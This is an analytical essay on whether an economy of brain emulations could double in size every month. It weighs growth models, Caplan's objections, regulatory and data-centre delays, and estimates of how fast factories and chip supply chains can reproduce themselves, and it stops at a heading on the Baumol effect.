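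The share of a fixed input can also shrink. The essay *Explosive growth from substitution* draws on a model of British economic history by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson. From 1750, Britain's population, wages and capital all grew quickly. If the economy had still needed land as much as before, rents should have risen sharply, but they stayed almost flat. The likely reason is that coal and steam replaced horses, firewood and the fields that supplied them. Ems would similarly reduce the economy's need for human labour.

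It is unclear how close today's economy is to that point. The labour share has not fallen much in the 2020s, but *Explosive growth from substitution* proposes measuring labour's share in just the supply chain behind AI, from chip design to electricity. A low and falling share there would mean that machines can already make more machines with little human labour. Trammell and Korinek mention unfinished work by one of them on the supply chains for robots and computer equipment. That work has so far found little sign of growth driven by self-reproducing capital.

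### The price of a machine worker

The fullest attempt to quantify these arguments is a 2023 review by Erdil and Besiroglu, then both at the research group Epoch AI. They wrote about AI, but their central calculation requires only a machine that does a person's job at a known cost. They give three reasons to expect explosive growth.

Research can make growth keep speeding up. If twice the workers and equipment make twice the goods with existing technology, and the bigger economy also discovers more, output more than doubles. Growth accelerates when the returns to reproducible inputs and the returns to research add up to more than 1. Erdil and Besiroglu take 0.32 for research from a study of the American economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so the returns to reproducible inputs need only exceed 0.68.

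Another is a one-off jump in output. Suppose machines take over 90% of tasks and do them almost for free, while people move to the remaining tenth. If σ between tasks is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. If that rise took less than about 18 years, growth would have to exceed 30% in at least one of them. The hundredfold figure is generous because it assumes unlimited machine labour. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves estimated that all the computers in the world at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

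The argument closest to ems is that the number of workers could simply grow very fast, with no new discoveries at all. Erdil and Besiroglu combine machine workers and other capital with constant returns, give labour an exponent of 0.7, and fit the result to American data for 2019. Ignoring wear and tear, they get

growth = 1,262 × s / p^0.7

where p is the price in dollars of the hardware that does one person's job. They put p at about $15,000, using chip prices of the time and Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Growth then reaches 30% a year at a saving rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country. The table gives the results for other prices.

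| Hardware for one worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Doubling time, saving 20% | Doubling time, saving 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $0.30 | 11.5 years | 5.8 years |
| $15,000 | $1.50 | 2.3 years | 14 months |
| $1,500 | $7.50 | 5.5 months | 2.8 months |
| $150 | $38 | 1.1 months | 2.4 weeks |

The $15,000 row gives the standard forecast of a doubling every year or two. Hanson's monthly doubling would require hardware about a hundred times cheaper. Computers have improved by more than that before, so the table alone does not make a monthly doubling look absurd.

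The $15,000 figure is optimistic. It assumes software as efficient as the brain, and an em that imitates individual cells would probably need much more computing. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, which is also within Carlsmith's range, the first row of the table applies. If capital loses 30% of its value a year to wear and tear, growth at a saving rate of 20% falls from 30% to zero. Erdil and Besiroglu need a saving rate of 40%, which some East Asian countries have had, to restore it to 30%. They also leave out robot bodies, though they mention industrial robots at around $100,000 each. If every worker needed one, growth would be 7%.

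The formula's least plausible implication is how little equipment each worker would have. When machine workers cost $15,000 each, the fastest-growing economy has only $6,400 of buildings, vehicles, tools and other capital per worker. American workers in 2019 had about 60 times as much. Some of that was housing, which ems hardly need, but a welder or a surgeon can't do much with $6,400 of equipment.

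How much this matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between workers and equipment. The formula assumes 1, while Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range for the United States of 0.45 to 0.87. At 0.5, even workers who cost nothing could raise the yearly output of a dollar of equipment only from $0.29 to $0.95. The economy would then double no faster than every 3.6 years at a saving rate of 20%, or every 1.8 years at 40%, however cheap computers became. At 0.87, the ceiling on yearly output per dollar of equipment is about $900, too high to matter. Nobody has observed an economy with modern technology and 60 times less equipment per worker, so there is little evidence for any of these values under those conditions.

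Erdil and Besiroglu also weighed nine objections, from regulation to the laws of physics, and gave none of them more than a one-in-three chance of preventing explosive growth. Given AI that can do nearly all work, they judged explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", which they define as a 33% to 66% probability.

They have sounded more confident since. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed both of them in *AGI is still 30 years away*, and Besiroglu offered a simpler calculation. A chip that costs about $30,000 can do roughly as much computing as a brain. If it ran software as good as a brain's, it could earn $50,000 to $100,000 a year, so the economy might double in about a year. Spending all those earnings on more chips would double the number of chips in two and a half to five months. Doubling it in a year would require spending 20% to 40% of the earnings. The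 calculation works only while chipmakers can expand production at the same cost and the new workers still earn today's wages.

In the same interview, Patel asked why AI could not speed up growth by building a city of robot factories in the desert that made more robot factories. Erdil was sceptical, saying that the semiconductor industry draws on materials and suppliers from all over the world and that doubling or tripling all of it would be very hard.

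Epoch AI later built a larger simulation called GATE, with Erdil as its lead author. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch AI reports adding three kinds of friction to the simulation, one of which stops workers displaced by machines from moving to other tasks. Growth was still explosive around the point of full automation. With 40% of tasks automated, it was 12% a year, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century. This is some evidence that the result does not depend on one convenient simplification, although GATE shares many assumptions with the earlier models.

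In a November debate hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. In the earlier interview, he had expected AI to be able to do all remote work around 2045. His dates have moved closer, but they concern when machines will be able to do the work, and the growth models cover only what happens after that. Besiroglu has turned to why most economists remain unpersuaded. According to the abstract of his Stanford talk, *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025), they expect growth of around 2% a year more or less indefinitely.

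### What a delay does to each forecast

Construction takes time, and Erdil and Besiroglu checked whether this would spoil their result. In an appendix they let investment respond to saving only gradually. If the average delay is D years and nothing wears out, the growth rate g satisfies

g + D × g² = sA

The delay multiplies the square of the growth rate, so it hardly matters when growth is slow and dominates when growth is fast.

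| Doubling time with no delay | With an average delay of three months | With an average delay of one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 years | 2.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 year | 14 months | 18 months |
| 1 month | 2 months | 3.4 months |

Erdil and Besiroglu are therefore right that delays do little harm to growth of around 30% a year. They add that China managed about 10% a year for long periods and 15% at its best, even though it could not make more workers in factories, so 30% does not seem far out of reach. Doubling every year would also survive a one-year delay fairly well. But to double every month with an average delay of one year, the economy would have to set aside new investment equal to its entire capital stock every five days.

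The case for a large rise in growth is therefore strong. It holds with a fixed supply of land, with people keeping some of the jobs, with realistic delays, and with σ between workers and equipment as low as 0.5, as long as machine workers are cheap. Depending on these assumptions, growth ranges from about 10% a year to a doubling every few months. Hanson's doubling time of a month is faster than most of that range, and cheap workers alone can't produce it. The factories, power stations and chip plants they use would also have to reproduce their own value in about six weeks, and whether they could is an engineering question that growth theory doesn't address.

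## The case that growth would barely change

Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, doubts that any economy could reproduce itself in six weeks, mostly for reasons other than engineering. He reviewed *The Age of Em* on Econlib in June 2016, and he and Hanson argued about it on their blogs over the following days.

Caplan called the monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He first objected that a claim so unlike anything on record deserves a prior probability (the probability one gives it before looking at the specific evidence) near zero. Hanson had argued that a 3D printer can already make half its own parts in about three days, and that growth has sped up enormously before. Caplan saw "superficial appeal" in the first argument and none in the second.

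Caplan also expected hundreds of bottlenecks. Zoning alone might be enough to hold growth back. Even the friendliest governments have plenty of rules, especially for technologies that threaten people in power, so regulation could still slow ems if they started in those places, as Hanson might suggest. Natural resources and good locations would run short. If ems were bad at any crucial task, biological humans would have to do it at their usual pace. Caplan said he would be amazed if ems doubled the world's growth rate, which today would mean raising it to between 6% and 7% a year.

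Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that a sceptic could have argued the same way before farming or industry. Obstacles probably did delay both, but people eventually overcame them. He agreed that people tolerate many delays in today's economy that would have to be removed, and said his book is mainly about what happens after that. He asked whether Caplan really thought nobody would ever remove them, even if doing so might let one city or nation dominate the world. Hanson suspected that Caplan would have given manned flight equally poor odds in 1850.

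Caplan argued in his rejoinder on Econlib that it is much easier to predict an invention than to predict that it will quickly transform society. He could accept a 1% chance of ems within a century, but if they did arrive, he considered one in a million a generous probability that the economy would double every month. Such an economy would have to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", he said, because bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He also thought Hanson was mechanically applying growth theory to a situation that its models were never designed to handle.

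Caplan's case comes down to four premises:

1. A monthly doubling is extremely improbable even if ems exist.
2. Growth models are a poor guide so far from the conditions economists built them for.
3. Obstacles grow with the speed of growth.
4. Competition between governments would not remove them, because voters and established interests would resist everywhere.

### How improbable a monthly doubling is

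Suppose each of Hanson's two arguments independently multiplies the odds of a monthly doubling by ten. Someone who starts with a probability of one in a million then ends at about one in ten thousand, while someone who starts at one in a hundred ends at about even odds. Hanson and Caplan could therefore agree completely about the evidence and still disagree widely about how likely a monthly doubling is.

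Caplan compares the forecast with other fantastic claims, nearly all of which turn out false, while Hanson compares it with past changes in growth. Hanson notes in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that two of those changes each raised the growth rate more than fiftyfold. In a debate about population, Cato Unbound's *Want to Bet?* (2011), Caplan had already said that he trusts the last two centuries more than the two hundred millennia before them.

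But two centuries are too short to support odds of a million to one. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives a chance of about one in three that a trend unbroken for 200 years will break in the next 100. The break could be small, or could be a collapse, so this isn't a forecast of a monthly doubling, but it does mean that Caplan's confidence has to come from his other premises.

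His figure also assumes that ems exist, and the last two centuries had none. Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy debated the same problem for AI in *The Great Inflection?* in 2023. Clancy observed that American growth per person stayed at about 2% a year while electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed daily life. Besiroglu replied that none of these technologies could fully replace a worker. An em could, by definition, so past steady growth is only weak evidence about an economy with ems.

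It is easier to defend a low probability for monthly doublings than for yearly ones. Hanson's reply to Caplan predicts monthly doublings only if ems exist and people have cleared the obstacles. The chance that ems would actually lead to monthly doublings is therefore the probability of that conditional forecast multiplied by the chance that people would clear the obstacles. In *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson also asked critics to judge his forecasts by how well they match what simple, widely accepted theory implies about his scenario. By that standard, a doubling time of a year or two is a better forecast than a month.

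Caplan predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would side with him. The nearest test is a survey about AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists to imagine that by 2030 machines surpass people at most mental and physical tasks and do them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The median economist expected American growth of 3.5% a year in 2050, compared with 2.5% without that assumption. The 80% range ran from 1% to 7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. Some economists pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Others mentioned that power plants, data centres and robotic factories take years to build.

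So economists broadly agree with Caplan, and they disagree with one another mostly about what capable machines would do to the economy, not how soon the machines will arrive. But the survey did not cover ems, and its scenario only requires machines to match the cost of human work, while the fastest growth in the growth models comes from workers who cost far less than people. Respondents also read a reminder in the instructions that regulation and social norms could delay the use of the machines, so their forecasts already include much of what Caplan has in mind.

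### Models far from home

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond develops Caplan's complaint about models. He is less sceptical than Caplan, since he expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically for a while. But he struggles to imagine growth of 30% a year lasting long, and he thinks the models that produce it are useful mainly as thought experiments.

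One of his objections is that the AK model requires exactly constant returns. If returns are slightly below constant, growth eventually fades, and if they are slightly above, output accelerates toward infinity. This is a serious problem for a forecast of the distant future, but it matters much less for an em era of a year or two, because growth slows only gradually in an economy where land's share is 5%.

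Hammond also argues that increasing returns in one business do not add up to increasing returns across the economy. A pizzeria that reinvests its profits can make pizza ever more cheaply, but people get tired of pizza, and new ideas about pizza don't necessarily help anyone make hamburgers. This counts against models in which a bigger economy keeps speeding up by making more discoveries. It doesn't apply to growth from simply copying workers and equipment, which needs only constant returns.

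Hammond's doubts about the data are harder to answer. Economists calibrate production functions on past growth, and very different functions can fit the same data. He quotes the economist David Deming on research into why some countries are richer than others, in which human capital explains "somewhere between 0 and 100 percent" of the difference. Hanson's 2001 model has the same weakness, since past growth can't show which exponents are right.

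Clancy similarly argues that a simplification that is harmless under ordinary conditions may determine the result under extraordinary ones. Coefficient Giving replies that refusing to look beyond the observed range would have failed before. World growth was 0.3% a year in 1400 and 3% in 1900, each higher than any earlier rate. Both points are fair, but unreliable models justify a wide range of forecasts, not confidence that growth will stay at 3%.

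Finally, Hammond asks who would buy all the output. A rich collector can own hundreds of cars but has only 24 hours a day to enjoy them. When a reader of Caplan's review raised a similar question, Hanson answered that an em economy would mostly produce what ems need to exist, such as computers, energy and cooling. That probably wouldn't satisfy Hammond, who thinks output has value only if humans value it. Part of the disagreement is about what to count. If ems buy computers with their wages, market value rises whether or not any biological person is better off.

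### Whether obstacles grow with speed

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on a later Econlib post by Caplan, asked which piece of infrastructure no amount of technology could double in a year. Caplan names kinds of obstacles in his posts, but no single decisive one. Clancy thinks no single obstacle would prevent explosive growth, but that all of them together probably would. Some industries would wait for planning permission and environmental reviews, others for clinical trials, aviation clearance or professional licences, and others for crops to grow. He put the chance of growth at ten times the past century's rate, lasting at least a decade, at 10% to 20%. Besiroglu began at 65% and ended by calling anything from 25% to 75% reasonable.

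How much a delay costs depends on how fast the economy would otherwise grow. Suppose every new machine has to wait D years for a permit after its buyer has paid for it. The machines that start work today are then the ones people could afford D years ago, when the economy was smaller. If nothing wears out, the growth rate g satisfies

g × e^(gD) = sA

where sA is the growth rate without the wait. This is harsher than the construction delay in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, where some of the equipment arrives early.

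| Doubling time with no permits | One-year wait | Three-year wait | Ten-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 years | 2.9 years | 3.9 years | 6.6 years |
| 1 year | 19 months | 2.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 1 month | 5 months | 11 months | 2.1 years |

Caplan is right that speed makes obstacles worse. A permit that takes a year to get lengthens the slowest doubling time in the table by about a quarter and the fastest one fivefold. An economy that still reviewed large projects for a year or more, as is usual today, could not double every month.

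The same table is evidence against his stronger claim. Even with a ten-year wait for every machine, all three economies grow much faster than today's economy. The wait would have to be between about 20 and 70 years to hold growth to 7% a year. Delays alone are therefore not a good reason to be amazed if the growth rate doubled.

A limit on quantity could hold growth down. If an office of biological officials approves a thousand sites a year no matter how many people apply, and the sites don't get bigger, the economy adds the same amount each year and its growth rate falls steadily. Ems could staff the office and read applications a thousand times faster, but only if the law let them. An essential input that nobody can multiply or replace would have the same effect.

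### One willing city

Hanson argues that growth could speed up even if only one place removed the obstacles. Suppose a city-state with 1% of world output starts doubling its output every year while everyone else grows by 3%. The world growth rate doubles within two years, and in just under seven years the city-state produces more than all other countries combined. If its output doubles every month, it overtakes them in less than seven months. Coefficient Giving also argues that a single country would be enough, and that countries would have a huge incentive to be the one that does it.

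History offers some evidence that such restrictions are hard to maintain. From the 1780s, England tried to keep its industrial lead by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export certain machines. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and by the 1840s Parliament had given up. But Besiroglu grants that regulation has arguably slowed nuclear energy and human genetic modification, and no country has pulled ahead of the rest by allowing them freely. He thinks governments would find it harder to restrict the replacement of human labour because the rewards are so much larger.

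The city-state would also have to make nearly everything itself. If it imported chips from countries that were still growing at 3%, their factories would limit how fast it could grow. Erdil gives a similar reason for doubting that a desert full of robots could take off alone. Competition makes it likely that somebody will try, but a prize as large as Hanson describes also gives rivals a reason to interfere. A government that expected its neighbour to dominate the world within months might well impose an embargo or attack.

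### Voters and data centres

Ems would live in data centres, and local opposition to data centres has become common in the United States. In August, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, though other states were hesitant to follow New York's statewide moratorium on new hyperscale centres. By October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had adopted a moratorium or a ban (ABC 10 News San Diego, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026). Some governments now act before any developer has proposed a project (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). This closely matches what Caplan predicted, and it has happened while most people still have their jobs.

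The effect on construction is less clear. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that local opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026. But Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis checked the moratoriums project by project and found that a project's site, permit or timeline usually exempts it. The firm estimated that only 2.3 of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas were likely to be late, and it expected 38 gigawatts to open across the country in 2027. Its count leaves out a pause by the environmental regulator in Texas.

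Voters have objected quickly so far but have not yet had much effect, partly because a developer turned away by one county can try the next. Statewide or national bans would be harder to avoid, and voters would have a stronger motive to seek them against ems, which would threaten nearly everyone's wages. Besiroglu suggests that the machines' owners might by then have enough power to shape the rules. Clancy objects that this assumes the machines have already become as powerful as forecast, which is the point in dispute. If early restrictions keep the machines weak, their owners never gain that influence.

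Shortages of power and other physical constraints also cause more delays at present than political resistance does. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, found moratoriums in many jurisdictions around the world, but physical constraints had delayed even more projects.

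## How fast factories and computers can copy themselves

Even if governments granted every permit at once, an economy could double every month only if its equipment could reproduce its own value in about six weeks. Hanson thinks today's manufacturing can already come close to that. But estimates that count the whole supply chain put the doubling time with today's methods at six months to a year and a half, even if people consume nothing.

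### A printer that makes half of itself

Hanson's main example is a 3D printer, in a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib. The printer can make about half its own components in about three days of constant use. It could copy itself in about six days if the other half took equally long, or about 33 days if that half took ten times as long. From this and similar estimates, Hanson concluded that today's manufacturing can copy itself in a few weeks to a few months. On Overcoming Bias, he adds that standard growth theory makes a monthly doubling plausible once factories can also make workers. But the AK model allows any growth rate, depending on how productive capital is, so the monthly figure depends on the estimate for factories.

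The RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, can print its own plastic parts, which are about half of the parts it needs. The rest, including motors, circuit boards and steel rods, must be made elsewhere, and a person has to assemble the printer. The motors need copper wire and magnets, which take mines, smelters and electricity to produce. The circuit boards need chips from a plant that costs billions of dollars.

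How fast industry can double depends on how much equipment is needed to make each part and how long that equipment would take to produce its own value. A car plant can finish a car every minute, but the car industry can't double in a minute. Allowing ten times as long as it takes to make a part therefore still starts from the wrong measure.

Suppose the industries that make motors and circuit boards produce 50 cents' worth of goods a year for each dollar of equipment. Even if they used everything they made to expand, they would double only every 17 months, and every motor they sold to a printer maker would slow them down. Printers can't outnumber the available motors, so in the long run the number of printers could not double any faster, even if printing took three minutes instead of three days. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, derives a general version of this rule. Each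 industry has a payback time, which is how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything its suppliers use up. The essential industry with the longest payback time limits how fast the whole economy can grow.

### Two estimates of about a year

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates how fast robots could multiply if AI did all the thinking. Davidson and Hadshar work at Forethought, a research organisation, and describe the piece as a rough research note. Their reasoning applies equally well to robots that ems control.

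Davidson and Hadshar's first estimate divides the capital in American manufacturing by its yearly value added, which is what factories sell minus what they pay for materials and other bought-in goods. On this reasoning, a factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion of value a year could pay for a second factory in a year. For 2022, they give $2.6 billion of value added and $5.4 billion of capital, which must be a slip for trillions. Value added was $2,684.5 billion, according to the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025), and the capital was worth $5,464.2 billion, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces official data. The slip doesn't affect the ratio, which is about two years.

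Two simplifications in this calculation roughly cancel out. New equipment starts producing before the two years are over, which shortens the doubling time to 17 months. Equipment also wears out, and if it loses 10% of its value a year, the doubling time goes back up to 21 months.

A more serious problem is that manufacturing holds only about a sixth of private non-residential capital, which totaled $34.8 trillion in 2023 according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*. The same data show how much the ratio differs between industries.

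| American industry, 2023 | Capital ($ billion) | Value added ($ billion) | Years of value added to match the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 489 | 1,221 | 0.4 |
| Durable goods, such as metals, machines and vehicles | 2,746 | 1,512 | 1.8 |
| All manufacturing | 5,679 | 2,840 | 2.0 |
| Mining, including oil and gas | 2,079 | 412 | 5.0 |

Davidson and Hadshar then shorten their two-year doubling time because better workers and managers would get more out of the same factories. They estimate that the best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and the best firms about three times as much. Multiplying the two would give a sixfold gain. They consider that too aggressive for new factories, so they divide the doubling time by two to four, which brings it to about a year or less. An em economy would get part of this gain almost automatically, since employers would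 copy their best workers.

The second estimate starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does about $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Building factories for the robots to work in also takes time, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the figure to one to two years. They then cut it to about a year or less, because up to half of a robot's cost today may be wages for mental work. They trust this method less than the first, with good reason. The robot earns $240,000 a year only while it has as much equipment to work with as a person has now, and only until competition from other robots lowers its pay.

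Davidson and Hadshar conclude in one place that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, and in another that doubling would take "a few years". Past growth gives some support to the slower figure. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, and even solar panels, smartphones and electric cars took about two years per doubling when demand was strong.

Output could also rise before there were many robots. Davidson and Hadshar imagine AI coaching human manual workers through phones with cameras and microphones, and ems could do the same. They estimate that better workers would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers switching to manual jobs would double it again. They multiply these gains and round the result to a one-off tenfold increase. That looks too high unless equipment increases as well. In the bakery's formula, twice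 as many bakers with the same ovens make only 59% more bread.

### Counting the whole supply chain

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, did not have to choose which industries to count. American government tables record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Binder added data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, and required that for every good

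output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out equipment + g × amount in use as equipment

where g is the growth rate. The highest g that all the industries can sustain together is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. It assumes that workers are machines and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. The table converts Binder's results to doubling times in months, and each row adds another cost to the rows above it.

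| | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers cost nothing | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers have to be built | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Equipment waits a month on average, buildings six months | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

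The six-month doubling time in the top row is the best evidence against Hanson's claim about today's factories. It is six times as long as he forecasts, even though it assumes free workers, no breakdowns and no construction delays. Binder got similar growth rates from a simpler calculation for 18 rich countries, so the result does not depend on anything peculiar to American industry.

An economy can't grow this fast with its present mix of industries. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1.1% today, and construction 19.5%, compared with 4.7%. He estimates that the United States would need several years to make that change. An em economy would therefore grow more slowly in its first year, but could work up to the rates in the table.

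On the other hand, companies chose today's methods when labour was expensive and capital was cheap. With plentiful workers, they could run plants harder, put up cheaper buildings that don't last as long, and return to older methods that used more labour and less equipment. Binder allows for all of these in the third part of his series, using production methods from as far back as 1947, and arrives at a central estimate of four to eight months for the doubling time. Consumption would lengthen that too. Even doubling every four months would be only a quarter of the growth rate Hanson forecasts.

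Binder reads economists' forecasts of slow growth as implicit predictions that full automation won't happen. The survey by Karger and colleagues can't show whether he is right, because his calculation requires machines that can do all tasks, and the machines in the survey's scenario could do only most of them.

### How practice could shorten the doubling time

Binder holds technology fixed, apart from whatever it takes to replace workers. Davidson and Hadshar allow for improvement by using experience curves, which describe how the cost of a product falls as its makers gain practice. If equipment costs half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as much of it, and the growth rate doubles.

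The amount of production needed to halve costs varies widely between technologies. In the studies that Davidson and Hadshar collected, costs halved after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production for computer hardware and after 2 to 10 for energy. They settle on 1 to 5 doublings for robots and 3 for the economy as a whole. If halving costs takes n doublings and the economy starts by doubling once a year, it has to grow 12ⁿ-fold before it doubles every month.

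| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Growth before the economy doubles monthly | Time this takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (computer chips) | 1.6-fold | 3 months |
| 1 | 12-fold | 16 months |
| 3 | 1,728-fold | 4 years |
| 5 | 249,000-fold | 6.6 years |

On the middle estimate, the economy would reach Hanson's monthly doubling about four years after it started to double every year. That would be late in the em era, and growth would keep speeding up afterward unless something else intervened. In the last row, the economy might never double monthly, because Davidson and Hadshar think world energy use has room to grow by a factor of only 1,000 to 10,000.

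All these times are probably too short. The figure of 3 refers to doublings of cumulative research spending, not of units produced, so it holds only if research keeps pace with output. Most of the industries behind the curves also took years to double, which gave engineers time to find the faults in one generation of machines before building the next. The first row applies only to chips, and an economy whose computers became cheap within months would still have to wait for steel, concrete and power stations.

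Davidson and Hadshar extend the curves further. They start from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots and calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion, a billion times as many. By then, the slow curve gives a doubling time of a few days, the middle one a few hours, and the fast one less than a second. The last figure is absurd. The others depend on starting with a product that hardly exists yet, and Davidson and Hadshar warn that factories and infrastructure might improve more slowly. Equipment as a whole can't grow a billionfold. If it grew 1,000 to 10,000 times, in line with how much energy use could grow, the middle curve would end at a doubling time of about two and a half to five weeks.

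Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the maximum speed at which machines could copy themselves. Some bacteria double within hours, but bacteria are too simple to build an industrial economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, double their numbers in days in good conditions, and rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore consider days or weeks a reasonable lower limit on the doubling time of machines that can make everything a modern economy needs.

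The fruit fly comparison has the same weakness as the 3D printer example. A fruit fly grows on fruit, in which a plant has already done most of the chemistry, just as the RepRap needs motors made elsewhere. Duckweed is a better example because it can double in a few days using little more than sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals. It shows that physics allows very fast copying, but no one knows how to build a steelworks that can copy itself that way. There is also no reason to think that evolution found the fastest design. Biology is therefore a weak guide, since factories might copy themselves either more slowly or faster than living things do.

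### Computers and bodies for ems

Copying an em's software would take about as long as copying any other large file. But every running copy occupies a computer, and a copy that does physical work also needs a robot body or another machine to control. Once a good em existed, the number of ems could jump almost immediately to as many as the world's computers could run. After that, it could grow only as fast as people and ems built more hardware.

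The size of that first jump depends on how much computing power an em needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI computing power in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip). If an em needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, Carlsmith's estimate for a brain, those chips could run about 56 million ems. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating each neuron's electrical spikes would take around 10¹⁸ operations per second, in which case the same chips could run only about 56,000 ems.

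The cost of an em differs just as much. Binder prices an eight-chip server at about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. An em that needed 10¹⁸ operations per second would occupy 33 such servers, worth $14 million. Even if it worked day and night at an ordinary American wage of $70,000 per 2,000 hours, it would take 46 years to earn that back. Davidson and Hadshar note that computing per dollar doubles about every two years. At that pace, it would take two decades for hardware to become a thousand times cheaper. The growth rates in Binder's table apply only once ems are cheap. He agrees that a thousandfold higher computing cost could be a strong drag on growth, but he doesn't expect the drag to last long.

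A data centre is the quickest part of the hardware to build. In 2024 the AI company xAI said it took 122 days to turn an empty factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 chips, but that doesn't include the time to construct the building or make the chips. Chip plants take much longer. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began building its first plant in Arizona in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took from April 2022 to December 2024. Binder gives lead times of more than a year for the specialised equipment inside chip plants. Even in a finished plant, an advanced chip takes about three months to make.

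If a chip plant took three years to build and the economy doubled every year, the economy would be eight times as large when the plant opened, so builders would have to start work on far more capacity than they needed at the time. If the economy doubled every month, it would be 69 billion times as large by then. Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which Binder cites as current best practice, took 168 days to build, and with monthly doubling the economy would grow to 46 times its size even in that time. Ems could work through the night and plan faster than people, and Binder thinks robot crews could finish most factories in three to six months. For the economy to double every month, both chip plants and ordinary factories would have to be built much faster than that.

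Whether chip production would prevent even a yearly doubling is disputed. A reader of Binder's post on the forum LessWrong suggested that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, because the industry is very complex and has long lead times. Binder answered that chipmaking is a small part of the capital required, so the economy could offset the delays by building more plants at once. He added that he had not studied the question in detail, and that his tables might hide a bottleneck within a broader industry. His argument is weaker if ems need 10¹⁸ operations per second, because computers would then be a large part of the capital.

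### Why AI computing can grow faster than an economy

The world's stock of AI computing power is already growing much faster than any economy. It tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which is a doubling about every seven and a half months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that it had grown 2.6-fold in a year, a doubling every nine months. The amount of new computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

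Part of this growth comes from better chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of chips Broadcom shipped from the line it makes for Google rose by about 65%, but their total computing power doubled. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, a 2.6-fold increase in computing over a year requires the stock of hardware, measured by cost, to grow only about 1.8-fold, which means it doubles roughly every 14 months.

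Even that pace depends on the industry being much smaller than the economy around it. Chipmakers and data centre builders buy steel, concrete, turbines and skilled labour from the rest of the economy, and they can outbid other customers because they still need only a small share of the total supply. An industry that makes up 1% of the economy and grows 2.6-fold a year would be larger than today's entire economy within five years. It would run short of inputs well before then unless its suppliers grew just as fast.

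In the second part of his series, Binder models a small automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a steady flow of investment from outside:

change in the sector's capital each year = g × its capital + outside investment

Suppose g is 0.59, Binder's figure for plants that run day and night, after allowing for construction delays. Starting from nothing, the sector grows 2.8-fold in its second year and 2.2-fold in its third. Its growth then slows towards 1.8-fold a year, the rate it can sustain without outside investment. More outside investment makes the sector larger at every date but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. A young industry can therefore grow as fast as AI computing does now, even if an economy made up entirely of such industries would take more than a year to double.

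## Work that stays slow when most work is fast

An industry can grow enormously and still become a smaller part of the economy. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that desktop computers have about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers' share of American business income peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0% (Jones and Tonetti, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, 2026), because their price fell faster than their use grew.

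If emulated workers sped up most work but some work stayed as slow as before, the slow work would take a growing share of spending and could eventually limit how fast the whole economy grows.

### The Baumol effect

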